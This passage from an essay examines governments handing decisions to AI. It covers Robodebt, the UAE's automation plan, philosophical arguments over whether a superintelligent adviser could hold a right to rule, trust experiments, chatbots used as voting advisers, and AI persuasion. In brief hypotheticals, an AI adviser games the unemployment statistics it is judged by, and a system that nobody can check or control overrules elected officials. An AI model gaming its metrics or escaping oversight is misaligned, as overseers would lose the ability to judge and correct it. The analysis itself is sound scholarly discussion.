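The target of half is also hard to interpret. Imagine a government with 1,000 services, of which the 500 least used handle 3% of all applications. Automating those 500 would meet a target that counts services but leave 97% of applications unchanged. Automating a few busy services, such as permit renewals, could change how most people deal with the state but add little to the number of services automated.

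Officials present the plan as a way to serve people faster, and Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, insisted that "People come first." Industry experts quoted in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) think that speed and predictability could give the country an economic advantage. Published criticism from inside the country is hard to find, but the UAE bans political parties and restricts the press, so silence there is weak evidence of consent. The obvious objection, given Robodebt, is that a quick decision is worth little to someone who cannot get a wrong one reversed. The plan has not yet produced any results that could test either view, or any failures to correct.

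### Accountability, appeals and incentives

In all five cases, people or institutions kept the formal right to decide. The Albanian court's principle that responsibility stays with the official is sensible and probably necessary. But ministers were responsible in Australia and the Netherlands too, and the harm continued for years. To prevent a mistake, an official needs time and knowledge, which the principle does not provide; it only establishes who is to blame afterwards.

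It would also be harder to apply to a far more capable system. Anyone at the Australian department with a calculator and one casual worker's payslips could have found the flaw in averaging, so the Royal Commission could fairly criticise those who didn't look. If no human reviewer could have found an error, a court would have to either punish an official for missing it or let everybody off. It might be better to hold ministers responsible for choosing to use a system that nobody could check. Otherwise the system could in effect make the decisions while the official was merely liable for them.

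Appeals face a similar problem. Carney could overturn a debt because anyone with the right documents could work out the correct answer. A reviewer who cannot work it out independently has to defer to the system or overrule it on a hunch. Even when errors are easy to check, appeals miss many of them. If a false debt is A$500 and disproving it means finding five-year-old payslips, many people will just pay. If 1,000 people receive false debts and only 50 appeal, the department can report that 95% of its decisions went unchallenged, even if all 50 win.

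A capable system could find the payslips itself and explain the calculation to the person in plain language. Governments could also let a successful appeal suspend the method for everyone, instead of correcting one case at a time. If Carney's rulings had suspended the method in 2017, Robodebt would have ended more than two years earlier.

The incentives to automate are likely to carry over most directly to superintelligence, because they do not depend on how good the system is. The budget counted Robodebt as a saving but left out the hours that recipients spent disproving debts. Diella brought Rama worldwide attention before it had done any procurement. *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (News On AIR, 2026) reports that the UAE government will assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI tools. An agency judged on speed has little reason to ask which decisions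 it should not automate. A superintelligence that made fewer mistakes would make this haste less dangerous, but it would also give agencies a stronger argument for skipping the checks.

We can't infer from these cases how often a superintelligence would be wrong, because two of them are famous for going badly and their technology was crude even for its time. They also don't show that people would have done better. In 2019 Norway's welfare agency admitted that it had misapplied European rules on taking benefits abroad. Prosecutors and judges had made the same mistake for years, and courts had wrongly convicted dozens of people, some of whom went to prison. These errors came from a shared misreading of the law, not from automation. Every Robodebt notice similarly relied on the same faulty calculation.

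A system that understood European law thoroughly would probably have caught the Norwegian error, because the officials seem to have been sincerely mistaken. Robodebt is a less hopeful comparison, because Australian officials had already received legal advice against averaging. A more capable system could only have given them the same advice, and they could have ignored that too, unless the system had the power to refuse to send the notices.

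## Whether better decisions give a right to rule

A system with the power to block the Robodebt notices could have prevented the harm they did. It would also have been overruling elected ministers, and someone would have had to explain what gave it the right to do so. This question of normative legitimacy remains even if the system is always right. Philosophers have discussed it since Plato proposed making philosophers kings. Most of their arguments concern rule by unusually wise people, and some apply to a superintelligence better than others.

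### The argument for rule by the competent

The case for letting the system decide has three steps:

- (a) Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how anyone made them.
- (b) The system knows which decisions are better.
- (c) Whoever knows better should decide.

Step (a) is hard to deny completely. A grain policy that causes a famine is bad even if every member of parliament voted for it after a fair debate. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher rejects judging a decision procedure only by its results, because that could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. He also rejects judging it only by its own virtues, such as whether those affected can understand it and take part, because a disastrous decision could then be justified on the grounds that the procedure treated everybody with respect. On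 his mixed view, good results count towards a right to rule but do not guarantee one.

Step (a) doesn't cover every decision, though. For example, no independent standard makes one choice of national anthem correct. The two ministers who disagreed about the flood barrier may each have been right by their own values.

Step (b) is more plausible for predictions than for judgements about what matters. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) warns against assuming that a system that sees more also judges better, since its training makes it more sensitive to some things than others. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue needed to act as society's guardians. But Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might have the necessary knowledge. Anyone who opposes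 its rule on principle therefore needs an objection to (c) that holds even if (b) is true.

### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of something like (c) in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Hikers on a glacier have good reason to avoid crevasses, whether or not anyone orders them to. If a guide is better than they are at spotting crevasses, they will avoid more by following her instructions than by judging each step themselves. On Raz's "service conception", this gives her authority over them. Her instructions replace their judgement, because hikers who weighed every instruction against their own impressions would lose most of the benefit.

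This kind of authority is limited. The guide has no authority over a hiker who knows the glacier better than she does, or over anyone's religion. Raz also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry.

By this standard, a finance minister's AI adviser could have authority over her on tax receipts without any law granting it. Authority over a whole country is harder to establish. In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Daniel Viehoff argues that in a society with many outlooks, citizens usually either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different experts. Even if AI systems outdid every human expert, the two ministers in the flood example would still have reason to follow systems with different instructions.

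Under Raz's theory, citizens don't need to understand an authority's reasoning, but they do need to be able to judge its record. Rost also argues that a superintelligence could make this difficult, because it would change the world in which they judged it and could anticipate and influence the statistics they used. For example, an adviser judged on unemployment might recommend training schemes whose participants aren't counted as unemployed. The adviser might also be the only one able to tell whether the unemployment figure still measured what people cared about.

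Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) starts from what governments owe the people they coerce. A jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence wrongs him, and Brennan thinks an ignorant electorate similarly wrongs the people who have to live under its choices. So he prefers "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, if it works better in practice. One version would give extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

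According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, Brennan claims that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power, not that knowledge entitles them to it. A parliament that is reasonably competent by today's standards might still come to count as incompetent if it ignored a far better machine adviser, because standards of competence rise with the available tools. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for an infected wound today may be negligent, whereas one who couldn't cure it in 1920 was not. Even so, Brennan's principle would require only that parliament use the adviser well. Giving the adviser the power itself would need a further justification.

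### Being right and being the boss

David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. Writing for Cato Unbound, an online debate forum, in 2006, he asked of the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a dietitian who knows what her neighbour should eat does not thereby have the right to lock his fridge.

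People do give ships' captains power partly for their knowledge, so the dietitian example isn't conclusive. Estlund also claims that the justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable citizen. In the Cato Unbound exchange, he considered giving economists or college graduates more say. Some citizens could reasonably doubt that these groups knew best, and he thought this defeated the justification even for citizens without such doubts.

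Citizens might find it harder to reasonably doubt a system whose forecasts had been publicly scored for decades. But they could still reasonably doubt its advice on how to treat pensioners, because nobody can score such advice. Critics also object that if reasonable disagreement defeats the case for rule by experts, it may defeat the case for democracy too, because reasonable people also disagree about democracy.

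In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's reply does not block every argument for rule by the knowledgeable. He makes a more modest objection to such rule: the options available may depend on who decides. Suppose a town votes during a drought to cut water use by 20%, and 90% of households comply. The town saves 18%. If an expert system instead orders a better-designed cut of 25%, but only 60% comply because they had no part in the decision, the town saves 15%. A superintelligence would presumably foresee this and advise the town to hold a vote. Someone who cares only about results could then defend democracy, at least until people became as willing to obey the system as they are a vote.

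Thomas Christiano's objection, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), is that people must be treated as equals and be able to see that they are. Everyone is fallible, and people's views of what is fair tend to favour their own interests. If a few people decide for everyone, the rest therefore have good reason to suspect that they are being neglected. Equal votes publicly show citizens that each person's interests and judgement count.

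A machine would avoid part of this objection because it would not rank any citizen above another, but the objection would still apply to the people who wrote its instructions. Rost adds that even if a superintelligence treated citizens as equals, they might be unable to tell. Christiano has also defended a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out the means. That could leave a trusted system with a great deal to do, though aims and means would be hard to separate, since choosing where to build a motorway also determines which village gets the noise.

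### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions. This can happen without machines seizing power. For example, a tax office might let software choose whom to audit while officials carry out the audits. Danaher worries that such systems collect data secretly, but he is more concerned that nobody can follow how they reach their conclusions. A person might then have the final say but be unable to check the software's conclusions. He thinks resisting these systems would be morally undesirable, but that people are unlikely to find a satisfactory way to live with them.

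In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing, although the company kept secret how the score worked. The court required that judges be warned about the score's limits and did not allow it to determine the sentence. Rost calls this kind of secrecy "opacity", which disclosure or better tools might cure. Incomprehensibility is worse, because people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because limiting the system to reasoning that people could follow would remove its advantage.

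That conclusion is too strong, because citizens can check some discoveries they couldn't have made themselves. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is the answer. Similarly, a superintelligence might find a tax loophole by methods nobody understood and then show officials the clause that creates it. But no comparable check exists for a claim that one pension system will be fairer than another over the next fifty years.

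Rost also tests a hypothetical superintelligence with limited legal powers against six criteria from political theory and AI safety. One is the absence of domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. A superintelligence that nobody could effectively control would dominate people in the same way, even if it never harmed anyone. It would also fail to give citizens reasons they could assess. Rost thinks these two failures call for new theory, while better institutions might fix two other problems, that its powers would tend to expand and that depending on a single system is dangerous.

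When one check on existing experts is weak, others can partly make up for it. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can question its governor and eventually replace her. According to Rost, these checks would fail together under a superintelligence, because they all require overseers who can judge its performance.

One objection is that Rost's criteria assume the answer, since they come largely from democratic theory and the machine is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that they give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that not every powerful body fails the criteria, but it doesn't establish that a government whose reasons nobody can follow must lack the right to rule.

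### The non-delegable core

Some writers accept that machines may decide better but would still reserve certain decisions for people. Zeynep Engin and David Hand described a "non-delegable core" of such decisions in 2025, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) restated the idea. The core contains decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require a moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making these decisions, rather than only review the results afterwards.

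Their argument rests on accountability and doesn't assume that people judge better than the system. Officials can log a system's outputs and inspect its logic, but authority also requires a person who can be punished, removed or overruled, and whose power can be traced back to the people being governed. Making the system more accurate doesn't provide such a person, and it makes officials less able to question the system's advice. Engin and colleagues call deference in such decisions "delegation by another name".

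They answer three objections:

- People write the rules that the system applies. Engin and colleagues reply that the core consists of cases where no rule written in advance is adequate.
- A second AI system could check the first. They reply that this adds a link to the chain of responsibility without ending it in a person.
- Machines can be more consistent than human officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They concede this, but reply that it improves the decision without providing anyone to answer for it.

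The boundary of the core is unclear. Every parking fine and tax assessment is an exercise of coercive power, so a strict reading would forbid Norway's automated tax returns, which work well. Engin and colleagues leave the details to later work in each field. Emergencies are also difficult, because if flood gates must close within a minute, waiting for a person to decide could itself have irreversible consequences.

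It is harder to say how many more mistakes we should accept to keep humans responsible. Suppose judges wrongly jail 12 of every 100 defendants, and a system would wrongly jail 8. Keeping the judges means wrongly jailing four more people so that all 100 have a person to hold responsible. On Danaher's mixed view, that might or might not be justified. Engin and colleagues don't allow human responsibility to be traded for accuracy within the core, which would be difficult to defend to the defendants if the system made no mistakes at all. Engin and colleagues could reply that the defendants would still be living under a power that nobody answered for, but many defendants would probably accept that to stay out of jail.

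The core also covers some harms that no single decision causes. One choice about which post to show a reader hardly matters, but millions of such choices can narrow what a population knows. No one could take part in all of them, so the paper calls for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it.

### Whether systems look most objective where nobody can check them

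People often defend automated decisions as neutral. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that AI gains its authority partly from appearing neutral, and they call such foundations "brittle". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI outputs can become more persuasive while responsibility for them stays diffuse. A stronger claim is that a system looks most objective where it is hardest to check.

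Suppose a system makes 100 inflation forecasts and 100 recommendations about fair pensions. Five forecasts turn out badly wrong, and 30 of the pension recommendations are unfair, but nobody can establish which recommendations those are. Anyone who counted only known mistakes would think the system was right 95% of the time about inflation and 100% of the time about fairness.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe two cases that fit this pattern. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade school leavers whose exams it had cancelled. Pupils could compare the results with their teachers' predictions, and the government abandoned the algorithm within days. In the other case, a widely used American healthcare algorithm used past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.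 An individual patient had no easy way to spot the error, and it came to light only when researchers examined the data.

The claim is less convincing where people can see that a decision is a moral one. In YouGov's spring survey, fewer Americans trusted AI to make ethical decisions than unbiased ones. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people see even accurate decisions as arbitrary when they cannot follow the reasons. The danger is therefore greatest when a moral choice looks technical. "Medical need" sounded like something a formula could measure, and the choice to measure it by spending attracted little attention. To avoid such mistakes, a government could publish the choices behind its measures before arguing about the system's accuracy.

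### An infallible adviser

Suppose three countries' parliaments each have an adviser that always identifies the best decision when there is one. In the first country, parliament may refuse the advice but always follows it. In the second, the law requires parliament to follow it. In the third, the advice is binding between elections, but each new parliament may dismiss the adviser. As long as the third country keeps its adviser, all three have the same policies.

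None of the theories was written for this case, but they suggest these answers:

| Theory | May refuse | Must obey | May dismiss after elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority as a service (Raz) | Members should follow the advice where it serves their reasons best | The same, with or without the law | Dismissal would usually be a mistake |
| Right to competent government (Brennan) | Acceptable while parliament follows good advice | Acceptable if it works best | Risky if voters are ignorant |
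| Acceptability to reasonable citizens | Legitimate, since parliament is still the boss | Illegitimate if citizens can reasonably doubt the adviser | Probably legitimate |
| Public equality (Christiano) | Legitimate if citizens have equal votes | Illegitimate if the adviser also sets society's aims | Legitimate if citizens keep equal control of the aims |
| Absence of domination (Pettit) | Depends on whether parliament could really refuse | Domination, however kind | Depends on whether parliament could really dismiss it |
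| Non-delegable core | Illegitimate for core decisions if parliament follows automatically | Illegitimate for core decisions | Illegitimate for core decisions |

Theories based mainly on results give little reason to prefer one country to another. Under the other theories, the preference depends on what parliament could do, which raises the question of whether a right to refuse means anything if nobody ever uses it.

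The British monarch can formally refuse assent to an act of Parliament, but none has done so since 1708. A refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis, so the right gives the monarch almost no control over the law. By contrast, a driver who crosses a desert without braking still benefits from having brakes. A right that parliament never uses still matters if parliament would use it when it had a reason to, and could cope with the consequences.

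A parliament that knew its adviser was infallible would never have a reason to refuse on grounds of error, but no real parliament could know this. Suppose that one of the adviser's 10,000 recommendations is bad. Parliament has a 90% chance of recognising the bad one, but it also mistakes 1% of the good ones for bad. It will object to about 100 good recommendations and probably to the bad one, so each objection has less than a 1% chance of being right. Refusing whenever it objects is worthwhile only if the bad recommendation would do more than 111 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A sensible parliament might therefore hardly ever refuse, but keep the right to do so for decisions that could be catastrophic.

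Parliament could also reject the adviser's recommendation without believing it was mistaken. Some questions, like the one about the anthem, have no best answer by an independent standard, and members can simply prefer a different option. If they followed the adviser on those questions too, year after year, we could reasonably suspect that they had stopped forming their own preferences.

### Consent and later generations

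Defenders of the adviser can reply that citizens might choose it democratically. Democracies already let central banks set interest rates and courts strike down laws. If 70% of voters chose to bind parliament to the adviser after a free and informed debate, the adviser's authority would come from that vote instead of its intelligence, and the expert/boss objection would be much weaker. The other 30% would not have agreed, but most laws also bind people who opposed them.

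It is less clear what such a vote would authorise if a company could change the adviser afterwards. Abiri uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, but his example of Meta's Oversight Board applies here too. Meta set up this court-like body to review its decisions about what people may post. Abiri argues that such a body can help justify how a company applies its rules, but cannot justify the company having so much power over public speech. Likewise, a vote for an adviser in 2040 would not authorise changes its developer made in 2041. Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises should set the rules, give reasons in familiar forms, and guarantee impartial review of contested decisions.

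A series of democratic votes can also produce a result that nobody voted for. Rost describes legislatures that see a system perform well in one policy area and reasonably give it another. If a country had 20 policy areas and handed one over every four years, parliament would control none of them after 80 years, and most of the people who cast the early votes would have died by then.

Engin and colleagues object that people not yet born cannot consent to such choices and may be unable to reverse them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that systems could preserve the values of the time they were built, while citizens lose the ability to challenge them. In Sahoo's simulation, people reach a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's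 assumptions and are not evidence about any real government.

The danger that an adviser will preserve old values depends on what it is infallible about. If British voters in 1900 had adopted an adviser that was infallible only about the best means to their own aims, it might have helped them keep women out of Parliament very effectively. An adviser that was also infallible about morality would have told them to let women in. Later generations would have better laws but still no say in them.

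Every constitution binds people who never agreed to it, so binding them can't always be wrong. But most constitutions let later generations make decisions, including decisions to amend the constitution, and a permanent duty to obey the adviser would take that power away. Thomas Jefferson thought even ordinary constitutions lasted too long. In 1789 he calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law expire after that period.

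A law that bound parliament to the adviser could expire on the same schedule. Its supporters would then have to win a new vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to repeal it. The vote would offer a real choice only if parliament could still govern without the adviser when the law expired.

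## Whether trust in existing institutions would rise or fall

Citizens who voted on whether to keep such an adviser would be influenced by how much they trusted it, and by how much they still trusted parliament. Three predictions about trust in existing institutions are plausible:

- Trust rises, because tax offices, benefit agencies and courts work faster and make fewer mistakes.
- Trust falls, because people feel that they have lost control over decisions that affect them.
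- Trust moves from experts, parties, the media and courts to the systems themselves.

All of these could happen at once. One voter might think better of a tax office that pays her refund in a day, feel that machines run the country, and ask a chatbot how to vote instead of reading party leaflets.

Trust in institutions was already changing before AI had much effect on it. In *A Crisis of Political Trust?*, Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues (2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries and found that between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points in democracies, while trust in the police rose by about 13 points. More recently, Edelman's annual survey found falling trust in nearly every kind of institution, including education, health care and financial services, as Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*.

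Parliaments have lost the most trust, but tax offices and benefit agencies are more exposed to AI because governments automate them more readily. If trust in parliaments keeps falling over the next decade, that alone will not be evidence that AI is reducing it, because it was already falling.

### An experiment on tax, welfare and bail

The most direct evidence on whether trust would rise or fall comes from a British survey experiment. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail. Each participant read one short description, or vignette, for each of these areas, which the researchers picked at random from five versions. One version had human officials doing the work. Another had an AI system doing much of it, faster and more consistently. The other three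 repeated this praise and then added a problem:

- **Dependency:** officials had lost the skill to check the system or manage without it.
- **Contestability:** people had little chance of getting a wrong decision reversed.
- **Assessability:** nobody could find out how the system reached its decisions.

After each vignette, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the government could be trusted and that the country was losing control over important decisions. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The table shows the average scores.

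| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised trust by half a point but also made people feel less in control. When people also read about any of the three problems, trust fell below its level with human officials. The share who felt a lack of control was 45.4% with human officials and 81.6% with a dependent government. (The paper also gives 45.4% as the share in the version with human officials who wanted the state to use more AI, so one of these figures may be an error, but the averages show the same pattern.) Among those who read about a problem, 66% to 71% wanted less AI.

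Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI for routine work, services improve, and trust rises. This encourages the government to automate more and let experienced staff go. When something later goes wrong, none of the remaining staff can explain or fix it, and people discover how little control anyone has. The early success causes the later failure, because a system that performed badly from the start would never have spread so far.

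The scores give a rough idea of when average trust might fall below its original level of 3.21. If people who know only about the benefits score 3.71 and people who also know about the dependency score 2.70, this would happen once about half the public had learned of the dependency. A government could therefore see good poll results for years while the dependency grew. This is only an illustration, since the experiment compared different vignettes at one time and did not follow anyone as their country automated.

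A superintelligence could explain every decision in plain language and hear an appeal within seconds, which might satisfy most people who complained that they couldn't assess or contest decisions. But it would probably make dependency worse, because the better it performed, the harder it would be to justify paying people who could do the work without it.

### What the vignettes can't tell us

The systems in the experiment were hypothetical, and no participant's refund or liberty depended on them. Participants came from an online panel that resembled the British population in age, sex and political affiliation but was not a random sample of it. They answered immediately, and half finished the whole survey within six and a half minutes. Few people's trust in their government changes by a full point that quickly, so the scores probably reflect a reaction to the story more than a lasting change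 of opinion.

The wording also made it easy for AI to look good in the welfare vignette, whose human version described waits of four to six weeks and inconsistent decisions, and to look bad in one of the tax vignettes, which ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described human officials who refused to give reasons or ignored appeals, so it is hard to know how much participants objected to AI and how much to bad government. The victims of Robodebt, for example, would have been furious even if human officials had sent the notices.

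The results were also less uniform than Wuttke and colleagues suggest in calling them robust across all three areas. In welfare, dependency lowered trust by only 0.24 points and poor contestability by 0.20, and neither drop was statistically significant. The finding on lost control is firmer, because the sense of lost control rose sharply in every area when a vignette included a problem.

People can trust an institution more while feeling less in control of it, as airline passengers do. But passengers give up control only for the length of a flight they chose. People who feel powerless under their own government might stop voting, or vote for whoever promises to switch the superintelligent systems off.

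### Chatbots as voting advisers

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours in September 2026 going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, explaining his principles and asking which candidates best matched them. Voters used to get this kind of help from parties, newspapers and friends, so conversations like his are a good place to look for signs that trust is moving to AI.

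Asking chatbots how to vote is still fairly rare in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found in October that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions about how to vote, or about 3% of all adults. Expectations had been higher in May, when 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

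But the answers depend on the question and the country. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to inform their vote.

In the Pew survey, 71% of people who used chatbots for the elections did so to check things they had heard or read elsewhere. These voters still used other sources, but they relied on a chatbot to judge them. A newspaper can keep all its readers and still lose authority if they check each story with a chatbot.

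Developers have tried to limit this role, with mixed results. Researchers at Princeton had people in five states ask ChatGPT for voting advice from their own accounts. Before the election, it said which candidate was better in only 2 of 576 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). About a week after the vote, when participants asked whom they should have voted for, it named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Researchers at Yale found far less restraint. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") reports that about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly talked to one of four systems in the weeks before the election. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

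The gap probably exists because the Princeton researchers sent fixed questions that mentioned a single priority, while the Yale participants could talk for as long as they liked. Real voters behave more like the Yale participants. Johnson began by telling ChatGPT that it had refused to discuss politics with him before. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose.

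A chatbot that matches candidates to a voter's own criteria may do little more than a good voter guide does. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the mayoral run-off. She already knew what outcome she wanted, and Claude told her to back the incumbent over another Democrat. Both Democrats advanced, so she could have voted for either. The choice of criteria is more sensitive. Rafael Batista, a researcher quoted by NPR, warns that a chatbot may select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, leaving the voter more confident but no better informed. The Princeton audit found some support for this. With memory switched on, ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly toward the user's own party, although after the election the shift was too small to rule out chance.

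### Whether chatbots deserve the trust

Tests of chatbots' accuracy on elections have produced very different error rates. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in an October study by a democracy nonprofit, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. On voting rules and deadlines, 13.9% of answers were wrong or out of date. Claude did worst on those questions, with about one in three answers wrong or out of date. Anthropic, its developer, objected that some of the testing was done through an interface for programmers, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the researchers said they had found similar results on the website. In an earlier study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy,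 Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two studies used different questions and tested different systems, so neither gives a general error rate.

A superintelligence would presumably get registration deadlines right, but it would still have to get them from somebody. Before the midterms, 78% of the answers to the Princeton group's questions about voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. After the polls closed, ChatGPT relied on the Associated Press for vote counts. In these cases people's attention moved to the chatbot, which still depended on existing institutions.

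That dependence may not be enough to sustain those institutions. If a million people learn an election result from a chatbot that has read the Associated Press, the agency still has to pay its reporters, but fewer people see its name or have a reason to defend it. In tests by States United, a group that works on election administration, ChatGPT mentioned the official state election website in only 39.4% of answers. Voters who never see the source can't easily tell whether they are trusting the chatbot or a county clerk.

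The clearest sign that trust may be shifting comes from surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that repeatedly polls people in dozens of countries. More respondents say they trust their AI chatbot than say they trust their elected representatives. They also trust the chatbot more than the companies that build it. But people choose their chatbot and can stop using it, while many of them voted against their representative. Chatbots also don't have to make unpopular decisions, such as raising taxes. If one took part in those decisions, for example as an adviser to a finance minister, its trust ratings would probably become more like a politician's.

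Some evidence also suggests that chatbots can support existing institutions. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment on the 2024 election with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the guide rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings toward supporters of the other party. People who intend to vote don't always do so, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if relying on a chatbot simply reduced people's interest in democracy.

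### AI persuasion

Trust in institutions could also rise or fall because the systems are persuasive. Wilkins's *Based Voters* describes research in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris bot changed the vote of about one participant in 21, and the Trump bot about one in 35.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that newer AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are a better test of persuasion than stated opinions, because people can say they agree just to be polite to a researcher, without giving up any money.

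Persuasiveness is a poor guide to accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of 19 models with almost 77,000 British participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most effective technique was to fill the conversation with factual claims, and a model that produces many claims quickly is more likely to include false ones.

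The effect on an election would depend on how many people had such conversations. If the 3% of American adults who wanted voting suggestions from chatbots had all talked to a bot as persuasive as those in the Harris and Trump experiment, and one in 25 had changed their minds, about one adult in 800 would have switched. That could decide a very close race if the bots all favored the same candidate. Ordinary chatbots are not supposed to favor any candidate, and people outside an experiment can end the conversation whenever they like. But a campaign could send a persuasive bot to people who hadn't asked for one.

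Political parties would be among the first institutions affected. A party that raises more money with software than with volunteers needs fewer volunteers, so fewer members would canvass, which is one of the main ways they meet voters who disagree with them. The party might win more elections even as fewer people felt it was theirs.

Persuasion also makes rising trust harder to interpret. Suppose a government introduces an AI system that answers citizens' complaints, and trust in government rises by half a point, as in the British experiment. The system may have solved people's problems, or it may have persuaded them to mind less. A poll would show the same rise either way. To tell the difference, researchers would need to check whether refunds arrived sooner and wrong decisions were reversed more often. They would also need to check whether trust rose among people who had used the service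 without talking to the system.

### The Habermas Machine

AI might also strengthen institutions by helping people agree. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought legitimate decisions should come from free discussion among equals.

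Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated vote to pick one. The members then criticise the winning draft, the system writes revised versions, and the members choose between them.

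The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after mediation. The researchers got similar results with a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

These effects are encouraging but modest. People still chose the human statement 44% of the time. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that a minority might be too small to influence the group's statement and yet suffer most from the result. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements did give weight to dissenting views, but a mention in a statement protects a minority less than a veto or a court does. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a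 group could agree on something false.

Garson also asked whether the process lets people explain their feelings and so develop empathy for the other side. Participants wrote to the machine and did not have to meet each other. A citizens' assembly that meets over several weekends is slow and expensive, but its members sometimes leave with more respect for people they used to dismiss. A system that finds a compromise in twenty minutes might produce a better text but leave participants as suspicious of each other as before.

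This matters for trust because a compromise has to last after the discussion ends. Suppose the coastal town's shopkeepers, farmers and pensioners accept a machine's proposal for movable flood gates, and costs then rise by a quarter. The groups might meet again to renegotiate if they had bargained in person the first time. But if they had dealt only with the machine, they would have to go back to it, and they would have little reason to trust each other if it failed.

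### Whether people who need each other less would keep shared institutions

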